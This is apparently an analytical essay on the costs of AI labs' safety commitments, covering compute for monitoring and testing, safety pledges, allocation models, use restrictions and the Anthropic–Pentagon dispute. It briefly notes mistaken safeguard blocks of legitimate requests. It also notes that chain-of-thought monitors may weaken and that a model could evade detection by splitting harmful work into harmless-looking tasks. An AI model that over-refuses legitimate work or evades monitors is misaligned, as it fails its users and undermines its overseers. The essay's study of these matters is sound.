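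There are also reasons to think the marginal value is closer to the average. A single lab's customers can switch to a rival, so demand for its models should be more elastic than demand for tokens in general. If a lab turns customers away instead of raising prices, as OpenAI did when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, the next customer would pay as much as the existing ones.

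| Source of the $0.16bn of computing power | Cost, $bn a month |
|---|---|
| Extra capacity at the usual price | 0.16 |
| Extra capacity at three times the usual price | 0.48 |
| Customers, if revenue rises with the square root of computing power | 0.53 |
| Customers, at average revenue per dollar | 1.00 |

The lab will use the cheapest source of computing power available, so the price of extra capacity limits its loss. A lab that can rent more chips at three times the usual price loses at most $0.48bn, however many customers are waiting.

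The last dollar spent on research computing should be worth about as much to the lab as the last dollar spent on computing for customers, since otherwise the lab would have moved some chips from one use to the other. In the square-root case, that last dollar is worth about $3.1 to the lab, and the same figure applies to chips that stand idle during a pause.

### Monitoring and testing

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% applies only to the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, which includes much of reinforcement learning but not the step that updates the model. OpenAI says classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power the more serious a case looks. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for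 models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially by type of work.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the 20% cost applies to internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing power it monitors, so the 20% can't be converted into a dollar amount. At the example lab, monitoring would add $0.04bn a month at the rental price if it covered a tenth of capability research, and $0.4bn if it covered all of it.

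The share is likely to grow, because researchers now give much of their work to AI agents, which use the same kind of capacity as customers do. The heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation each use more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to OpenAI. If that figure is at API prices, the example lab would need about $1,100 of computing power a day to supply each user's tokens. Monitoring that use would cost about $220 a day per user at the rental price, or $1,400 if the lab could have sold the capacity at full price.

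The 20% overhead may not last. Part of the system reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but both suggest that the chain of thought will become less informative as models improve. A lab could respond by sending more cases to the expensive investigators, which would raise the overhead. If it left the system unchanged, the same 20% would provide less safety.

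Testing is also getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that larger tests use more and more computing power, and that new models score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish them. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of one such test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, says that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Buying 50 of them for a test would cost $2.5m to $5m. A small testing company might be unable to afford that, but the example lab's revenue is more than $5m an hour.

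Running tests repeatedly may cost a lab more than buying them. Some evaluators told Axios that testing should happen during training instead of just before release, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company before it is released. If a full set of tests uses $10m of computing power at rental prices, running it at ten points during training costs $100m. A lab can also keep costs down by limiting testing. Outside researchers often share one connection to the model with a cap on usage, and some now get days to test it instead of weeks, as they did before.

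### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's pledge to its Superalignment team shows how much the cost of such a promise depends on its wording. The team never came close to using the pledged 20% of computing power, yet Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Quartz adds that Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team it could have no more than its existing budget. The team lasted less than a year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts its actual share at 1–2%. If that percentage and the pledge refer to the same total, the team got less than half of even the smallest version of the promise, 5% a year for four years.

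Suppose the example lab made the same pledge, and would have used $0.2bn of its $3.0bn of monthly computing power for safety anyway. If the pledge means 20% in every year, the lab needs $0.6bn a month for safety, $0.4bn more than it had planned. Over four years, the extra computing power comes to $19.2bn at the rental price. If the pledge means 5% a year, the lab needs $0.15bn a month, which is less than it had planned to use, so the pledge adds no cost.

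OpenAI also promised a share of the computing power it had secured "to date", which is a fixed amount. Suppose the example lab doubles its computing power every six months and, without a pledge, would have kept giving the same percentage to safety. Its planned safety computing would then reach the promised $0.6bn a month (at today's prices) after nine and a half months, and the pledge would have no effect from then on. The total cost would fall from $19.2bn to about $2.2bn. By the end of the fourth year, 20% of the original computing power would be less than 0.1% of the lab's total.

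### What counts as safety work

Most researchers would count alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities as safety work. Other work is harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Protecting a model from thieves prevents misuse, but the company would want to do this anyway because the model is valuable.

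A lab can meet a pledge by relabelling existing work. The example lab needs to show $0.6bn a month of safety computing and has $0.2bn. If it already spends $0.16bn a month on monitoring and $0.24bn on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it can count both as safety work and reach 20% without reassigning any chips, so the commitment costs it nothing. The lab's report could still be accurate, since monitoring and training of this kind do make models safer.

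Something similar happened to OpenAI's pledge. People inside and outside the company understood that the computing power was for the Superalignment team. After OpenAI disbanded the team, it said it was still keeping the commitment, which Altman described as covering safety work across the whole company. On that reading, safety work other teams were already doing could count towards the 20%.

To prevent relabelling, a lab would have to publish its list of safety activities and their current use of computing power when it makes the promise, so that outsiders could count only the increase. The figures would still be hard to check. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running models, as Gan notes, but separating safety research from capability research is harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety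 research only, which would at least let outsiders see what the lab was counting.

Real safety research can also improve a lab's products, which lowers the net cost of the pledge. If a quarter of the extra $0.4bn a month produces results that the lab would otherwise have paid its capability researchers to find, the net cost is $0.3bn a month.

There is little public information on how much computing power labs use for safety. Gan cites a figure from Anthropic that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. The equivalent share at the example lab is 9%. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic may define safety differently from others.

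### Who should give up the computing power

Gan's model asks whether the chips for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. It divides a single lab's computing power so that

*x + s + i = 1*

where *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety and *i* the share for customers. The shares start at 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers a period of 18 months, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at nearly everything. The lab's computing power doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers can lose.

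Taking the chips from customers reduces their service immediately but delays nothing, while taking them from capability research leaves customers' present share intact but makes them wait longer for better models. Halving the research share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, or by 7.5 months if computing power doesn't grow. After the period ends, the lab no longer needs chips for capability research and may be able to give them to customers. Gan calls what customers gain from reaching that point a month sooner "the value of finishing".

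Slower capability research also gives safety researchers more time to learn before each stronger model arrives, but it leaves people exposed to each existing model for longer. In the main scenario the extra time matters more, and a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a chip taken from serving customers.

To weigh these effects, Gan starts from the point where customers have already given up enough chips to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, which leaves them with 35.2%. Taking the next chip from capability research is then the better choice if finishing that research would raise the value of customers' service by less than 34%. Value rises with the square root of computing power, so a 34% gain takes about 1.8 times as many chips (1.34 squared), which puts the funding threshold at 63.5% of the lab's chips. Chips for extra safety should come from customers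 if they could use more than that share after the period ends, and from capability research if they could use less.

Whether safety work should take its computing power from customers or from capability research depends on the lab's hardware and market. If every chip that capability research releases can serve customers, customers' share of computing power rises from 45% to 95%, and safety work should draw on that share. If none can, because the lab built those chips into clusters suited only to training, customers' share stays at 45% and safety work should draw on capability research's share.

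The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, "either" means the answer still depends on how many of the released chips can serve customers.

| Change to Gan's main scenario | Funding threshold | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Either |
| Capability research starts with 65% of chips | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of chips | 46.6% | Customers |
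| Three quarters of safety progress needs no chips of its own, up from half | 75.2% | Either |
| Nine tenths of safety progress needs no chips of its own | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Value of service levels off faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Value of service levels off more slowly (power of three quarters) | 42.9% | Customers |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service in the period, up from 11.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |

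A lab with a large research share can spare a chip from research more easily, because the loss slows it down less. If most safety progress comes without dedicated chips, buying more chips for safety achieves little, while slowing research still gives that progress time to happen. If the value of service levels off quickly, taking chips from customers who have few left hurts them badly. The length of the period hardly affects the threshold, which is about 61% at both 9 and 36 months.

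Gan applies the model to Anthropic's accounts. If research takes more than 64% of spending on computing power, extra computing power for safety should come from capability research, no matter how many chips customers could use. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and 73% went to other uses. The 2026 figure is above 64%, which suggests that Anthropic should take extra computing power for safety from capability research.

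That conclusion is less certain than the nine-point margin suggests, because "elsewhere" includes free users, internal use and safety work. If safety work takes 6% of the computing power used elsewhere, capability research's share falls to about 69%, and free users and internal use would need only another five points to bring it below 64%. Other estimates that Gan collects fall on both sides of 64%, with OpenAI putting about three quarters of its computing budget into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The example lab gives two thirds of its computing power to capability research, just over 64%.

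The 63.5% threshold comes from assumed shares and square roots and from risk figures in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so it is not an estimate of anything in the real economy. The risk figures include a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, but lowering that chance to 25% leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold depends heavily on the square root for customers. Replacing it with the value that an elasticity of about 1.1 implies raises the threshold to almost 60,000%, which means capability research should always pay.

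Gan also measures cost by what customers lose, and the model contains no prices. A lab deciding how to keep a commitment will consider its own finances instead. It might slow its research to protect its paying customers, or protect its research because it fears a rival, even if the model favors a different choice. To estimate the cost of the commitment, an analyst needs to know which chips the lab would actually move.

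Safety pledges usually promise a constant share of computing power, but in Gan's model a share that starts high and then falls works better for the same loss of service to customers. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all chips used for safety and returns to 5% halfway through the lab's progress. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share. Early research protects against all the dangers that follow, and customers lose less early on because the models they give up are weaker. The advantage could disappear if stronger models made safety research much more productive.

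### The price of a guarantee

A lab or regulator could promise a level of safety instead of an amount of computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out how much this would reduce service to customers. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months. It must keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

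Under one policy that keeps both promises, the lab uses all of its chips for safety work for a year, then follows its original research plan a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the plan needs only 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and the lab keeps using the rest for safety. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13% of the value of the service they would have received, because most of that value comes near the end, when the lab has far more chips and better models.

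The guarantee requires a smaller loss if the regulator knows more about how productive safety research is. The 13% loss provides protection even if that research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central figure. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central figure, seven and a half months of safety work would be enough, and customers could have 38.9% of the chips afterwards. The loss would then fall to 4.1% over five years, though it would still be about half over the first two.

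For a company, the five-year percentages are far too optimistic. At its present revenue, the example lab would forgo $150bn in 30 months without customers. The model assumes that the lab's computing power keeps doubling throughout, but a lab with no income would struggle to pay for that. It also assumes that customers return to full service as soon as the period ends, and leaves out rivals who might have taken them. Like the funding threshold, the results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and the central figure for productivity is the one that fits those judgments.

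The comparison between the two kinds of promise is more robust. A lab that promises a fixed share of its chips knows the cost in advance but not the benefit. If safety research achieved nothing, giving it a quarter of the chips and slowing capability research to make room would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because people would live with each dangerous model for longer. A lab that promises to keep risk below a ceiling can't be sure how long this will delay development. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay at the central estimate of safety research's productivity causes a 25-month delay if the research is half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. The lab could therefore face a delay several times longer than it expected, which would greatly increase the temptation to break its promise.

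### Confining costly safeguards to risky tasks

Expensive safeguards look hopeless in a competitive market if a lab has to apply them to everything. But most of what a model does could not cause a catastrophe. If a lab uses the costly treatment only where one is possible, the overall overhead is:

*overhead = share of tasks treated × (cost multiple − 1)*

A safeguard that makes a task 100 times as expensive adds only 9.9% to the total if it applies to one task in a thousand, assuming tasks otherwise cost the same. For the example lab's customers, that is $79m a month at the rental price, about half the cost of a 20% overhead on everything. With that budget for each such task, the lab could have several models check every step, or use a slower model that it had designed to be transparent and had examined especially thoroughly. Customers might choose to pay for this when they give an agent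 a critical task, such as moving a large company's main database.

The lab could identify dangerous tasks as they arrive. It could also arrange its work so that danger arises in only a few places, much as a company lets a few employees make payments from its bank account and has everyone else send requests to them.

The main objection is that the lab has to know in advance which tasks are dangerous. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the attack on Hugging Face that month, it extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models above a certain level of ability could use tools. A model trying to avoid detection could make the problem worse by splitting a harmful project into many tasks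 that each look harmless.

Flagging harmless tasks by mistake can greatly increase the overhead. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and the lab's filter catches all of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The compute-intensive treatment then applies to 1.1% of tasks instead of 0.1%, and the overhead rises from 9.9% to 109%. To keep the overhead below 20%, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless task in a thousand.

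The share of dangerous tasks may also be much larger inside a lab than among its customers. Building the next frontier model is one of the most obvious candidates for special care, and capability research takes two thirds of the example lab's computing power. A safeguard applied at that scale could not use anything like 100 times as much computing power. OpenAI's system uses its compute-intensive investigators only for the cases that lightweight classifiers flag, and it still adds about 20%.

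## Customers and contracts lost through restrictions on use

Limits on use need little computing power, but they can cost a developer sales. The right quantity to estimate depends on how the developer loses those sales.

| How a restriction loses business | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| The developer refuses a group of customers | What the group would have spent, less what it still spends on products it may buy |
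| The developer accepts a customer but forbids some uses | Revenue from those uses, plus any other business the customer withdraws in response |
| Safeguards block legitimate requests by mistake | The number of mistaken blocks, the chance that each one loses business, and the value of that business |
| Buyers dislike a term that the developer imposes for safety, such as storing their requests | Revenue from buyers who reject the term, for as long as it applies |

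Customers who are refused one product often buy another from the same developer. Forkast reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through two American verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. A company in neither programme can still buy Fable 5.1, so Anthropic loses only the extra amount the company would have spent on Mythos.

In all four cases, the loss is the contribution from the departing business over the time it would have lasted, less whatever the freed computing capacity earns from others:

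*customer loss = monthly contribution of departing customers × months they would have stayed − contribution the freed capacity earns from others*

Suppose the example lab refuses a group of customers who bring in 2% of its revenue. They pay $100m a month and use $16m of computing power, so they contribute $84m a month, or about $1.0bn a year. The lab loses all of that if nobody else wants the capacity, and another $0.2bn if it has to keep paying for the idle chips. It loses almost nothing if other customers are waiting to buy the capacity at the same prices, and about $0.6bn if they will pay only half as much.

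The queue of waiting customers may run out before the refusal ends. If the refused customers would have stayed for three years and the queue runs out after six months, the lab loses little at first, then $84m a month for 30 months, or $2.5bn. With no queue, it would lose $3.0bn over the three years. If half of the remaining customers would have left every four months anyway, roughly as fast as the early users in the OpenRouter study, the loss with no queue would be about $0.5bn.

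### Requests blocked by mistake

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards routed risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* cites early data from Anthropic showing that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of sessions in which harmless requests were rerouted must be lower, because some of the requests were dangerous. The safeguards also cover distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic would want to stop rivals from doing that even without a safety promise, so sales lost by blocking distillation are not part of the commitment's cost.

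Suppose the example lab's safeguards interrupt 5% of sessions, four fifths of these interruptions are mistakes, and a tenth of the mistakes lead customers to take equally valuable work to a rival. The lab then loses 0.4% of its contribution, or about $17m a month. The loss could be larger because mistakes will be concentrated among customers such as security firms and biology laboratories, and a customer whose main work keeps setting off the safeguards may close its whole account.

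A developer can sometimes resolve a problem with restrictions for one customer. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

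### Terms that buyers dislike

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep prompts and responses for 30 days. According to the Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, consumer plans already had a retention policy, so the change affected organisations whose workspaces had zero data retention, where Anthropic stored nothing. Mentat, an anonymous site, says the rule exists because an attacker may try hundreds of slight variations on a request until one gets through, and a developer that deletes each prompt on arrival can't see the pattern. Mentat also says that Microsoft's lawyers would not put proprietary data through the model, though an anonymous page is weak evidence for that.

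Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus, and Mowshowitz counts it among several causes of the company's weaker third quarter. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Each percentage point of growth in that quarter was worth about $116m of revenue, so if the retention rule reduced growth by two points, Anthropic lost about $230m of revenue.

In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative that automatically monitors for misuse on the customer's own cloud (TechRadar, *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*). Forkast says Anthropic developed it with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Visa. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

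The loss from an unpopular term therefore lasts only until the developer finds a replacement that buyers will accept, which took at most five and a half months in this case. Suppose a tenth of the $1bn a month that the example lab's new model adds would have come from buyers who held out that long. The lab would lose about $0.35bn under calendar decay. Those buyers' continued spending on older models doesn't reduce this figure, because the $1bn includes only what the new model adds.

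### The dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company that refuses to allow a use of its product can put far more business at risk than that use would have brought in. This happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

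On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. He also warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

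The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower, excluding the company from procurement for national security systems.

The government's main argument is that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. In January, Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits, and that an Anthropic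 executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department is running it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

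### How much business was at stake

The agreement was worth at most $100m a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February, which Particle News puts at roughly $14bn.

Anthropic's own estimates of its losses were much higher. In the complaint it filed on 9 March, it said "hundreds of millions of dollars" were at risk in the near term, according to Fortune (2026). In a court filing quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, chief financial officer Krishna Rao projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk, and that the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars". The larger figure depended on how many customers would conclude from Hegseth's announcement that they had to choose between Anthropic and the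 military.

Several facts suggest these figures are too high. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had an incentive to show severe harm. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary one on 26 March, so most of the measures Rao was worried about did not stay in force for long. The figures also measure revenue instead of contribution, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could have sold much of the freed capacity to other customers. On the other hand, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew almost fivefold between February and the third quarter, and any customers it lost might have increased their spending too.

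The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the government customers that moved to cut off Claude within days. But Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If OpenAI took over the whole $100m a year, that would be 0.25% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the direct gain to rivals was probably small as well.

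To judge how much the promise cost to keep, an analyst needs to know the loss Anthropic expected on 26 February. By then the company knew what Hegseth was threatening, but not whether the government would go through with it or whether the courts would allow it. If Anthropic saw a 20% chance of losing $3bn of revenue and an 80% chance of losing $0.3bn, for example, its expected loss was $0.84bn. That is more than eight times the yearly value of the agreement, and over two thirds of it comes from the less likely outcome.

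Anthropic might have incurred some or all of that loss even if it had never published a limit. It said that giving up the two limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created it. If it would have refused these uses anyway, the loss belongs in the baseline and is not a cost of keeping the promise.

### Where the litigation stands

Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. The judge set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors, but noted that the department remains free to choose its own suppliers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists a government appeal as still open in October.

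The department had also excluded Claude under a separate 2018 act on procurement security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had stressed that Anthropic can't interfere with a model it has already delivered, but that doesn't address how Anthropic might design the next one.

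Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin reported in October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but contractors can still use it for other work. Anthropic therefore still faces the loss that Rao put at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the risk of losing billions has gone, but it would return if the government won its appeal.

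### Gains from a reputation for safety

A refusal can also attract customers, and any contribution they bring reduces the cost of the commitment. At the example lab, a 2% increase in contribution due to reputation would offset the loss from refusing the customers described earlier. The table shows how much other revenue Anthropic would have had to gain to offset each possible loss, taking "hundreds of millions" as $0.3bn and "multiple billions" as $3bn.

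| Revenue lost in a year | Gain needed at February's rate of revenue | Gain needed at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1bn (the agreement) | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| $0.3bn (defence work) | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| $3bn (customers across the business) | 21% | 4% |

A gain large enough to offset the loss of the agreement alone is plausible, but a gain of 1% or 2% would be impossible to see in Anthropic's total revenue, whose annual rate more than tripled between February and May. Buyers also had many other reasons to choose Claude. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. The shortage of computing power reduces the loss from a refusal, but it also limits the gain, because a developer with customers already waiting can't serve many of the new ones its reputation attracts.

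The survey evidence is hard to interpret because "security and safety", the most common reason for switching models in Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, combines two things. A bank that asks about security usually wants to know who can see its data, and Forkast calls control over data the main barrier to business adoption. Data control has little to do with refusing to support autonomous weapons. Security and safety can even conflict, as when Anthropic began storing customers' prompts to catch misuse and drove away some of the buyers who cared most about security.

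In its prospectus, Anthropic presents its public-benefit structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If Anthropic were confident that investors saw costly safety measures as good for sales, it would have little reason to do this.

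Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the president's order and the designation. Nolan adds that the company expects the dispute could harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

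The prospectus also covers the export restrictions that the Commerce Department placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The order barred access by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company switched both models off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* suggests that someone had got around the models' safeguards shortly after release. Anthropic was legally required to obey the order, so the lost sales are not in themselves a cost of its commitments. But if the quarrel in February made officials quicker to act, part of the loss is a cost of Anthropic's refusal. The example lab would at first lose about $33m for each day without its new model.

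Sales records could provide better evidence of how much business Anthropic gained or lost by refusing. An analyst with access to them could compare how Anthropic's growth changed after February among buyers likely to approve of the refusal, such as European public bodies, among defence contractors, and among buyers with no stake in the matter.

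## The cost of publishing reports and admitting outside testers

Five of the nine lapses in the breach record described earlier involved promises to publish safety reports or admit outside testers. To keep these promises, a developer spends staff time, gives up some secrecy and sometimes loses days of sales. The lost sales cost much more than the staff time, so the total cost depends mostly on whether the work delays a release.

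### Official estimates of staff time

Governments often estimate what a reporting rule will cost before they adopt it, which gives a rough check on the cost of similar voluntary promises. The estimate closest to a frontier developer's work is unofficial. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit, covers the strictest rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation in Brussels. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a size no company had reached at the time, it arrives at about €1.4m, or 0.07% of the investment in the model:

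- €644,000 for five extra employees who test the model for a little over five months
- €410,000 for outside evaluators
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking the company's own work

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs. But it assumed San Francisco salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation after a failed first one, and both assumptions raise the total.

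The official European figures are for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI and verification at another 2–5%. The full assessment derives these percentages from an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. Such a system would need €6,000–7,000 of extra work on data, documentation and information for users. Where the rules require an outside body to review the documents, the review would cost €3,000–7,500. Applying 5% to The Future Society's €2bn model would give €100m, about 70 times the memo's own estimate. Paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to a training budget, so these percentages are of little use for estimating costs for frontier models.

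The Commission started with a maximum of about €10,800 per system and subtracted roughly a third for work companies would do anyway. Deciding how much to subtract is the baseline problem again. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that the Commission left out quality management systems because most AI companies already had them. Ben Mueller, who wrote a rival estimate for the Center for Data Innovation, included them at hundreds of thousands of euros each.

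In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required developers of the largest models to report every quarter. The reports would have covered red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The department expected reporting to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across the affected companies, which numbered at most 15. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. If the rule affected only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

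Three industry groups called the official figure far too low. Rinehart also cites a government audit that found some such estimates far too low and others far too high, including one that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But at $500 an hour, which matches the $1m a year assumed earlier for an engineer, 333 hours cost about $0.17m. If the true figure were ten times as high, each company would still pay $1.7m.

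The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates the bill's cost to the state, but not to developers. The state's costs include about $2m a year for eight posts and outside consultants at its justice department. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots how long it would take to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or $0.5m to $1.4m at $500 an hour. This is weak evidence, but it is in line with the other estimates.

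These laws also reduce the extra cost of a voluntary promise. SB 53 requires a report before or at release, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers that already disclose the required information in their model cards (the reports they publish with a model) count as complying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar duty in the amended RAISE Act. For a developer that obeys the law, a promise to publish a report on time now adds cost only where it requires more than the law does, for example more detailed results.

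### Information useful to rivals and litigants

A report might show rivals how a developer trained or protected its model, or show a court that the developer knew about a fault. None of the estimates above includes the cost of such disclosures. That cost would have been small under the Commerce Department's rule, because the government would have kept the reports confidential.

A developer can keep most of the voluntary promises without telling rivals much about how it builds its models, because the promises leave room to protect secrets. Nolan and Kahn quote the White House commitments, under which companies report tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The Seoul commitments make an exception for sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. The National Law Review notes that the 2025 RAISE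 bill let companies redact trade secrets from their safety protocols.

Useful information is harder to keep from litigants, because they want the test results themselves. If a report makes the example lab one percentage point more likely to lose a $500m lawsuit, the expected cost is $5m, or $10m if the report affects two such cases. The cost would be lower if the court could have obtained the same results from the lab's internal records, or if having warned customers helped the lab's defence.

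### When the work holds up a release

Reports and outside tests delay a release only if they finish after everything else. Suppose the example lab needs 14 days after finishing a model to prepare servers, prices and instructions for customers before selling it. If staff need ten of those days to add the final results to the report, the report causes no delay. If outside testers need 17 days with the finished model, they delay the release by three days, which costs about $0.1bn under calendar decay.

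| One release at the example lab | Cost, $m |
|---|---|
| Ten people working on the report for two months | 1.7 |
| Five people supporting outside testers for a month | 0.4 |
| Outside testers' fees | 0.5 |
| Three days' delay | 99 |

The staffing and fee figures are assumptions, but they would have to be far too low to change the result. They total $2.6m, which the lab would lose in less than two hours of delay if the new model added $1bn a month. Even if it added only $200m a month, a three-day delay would cost $20m.

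The Future Society's memo leaves out the cost of delay. The memo's five months of extra testing cost €644,000 in salaries. If the example lab did all of that testing after its model was otherwise ready for sale, the delay would cost $3.5bn.

A lab can avoid most of the delay by starting early. Staff can draft the report during training, and testers can begin with a nearly finished version of the model. Some tests still have to wait for the final model, because late changes can make earlier results out of date.

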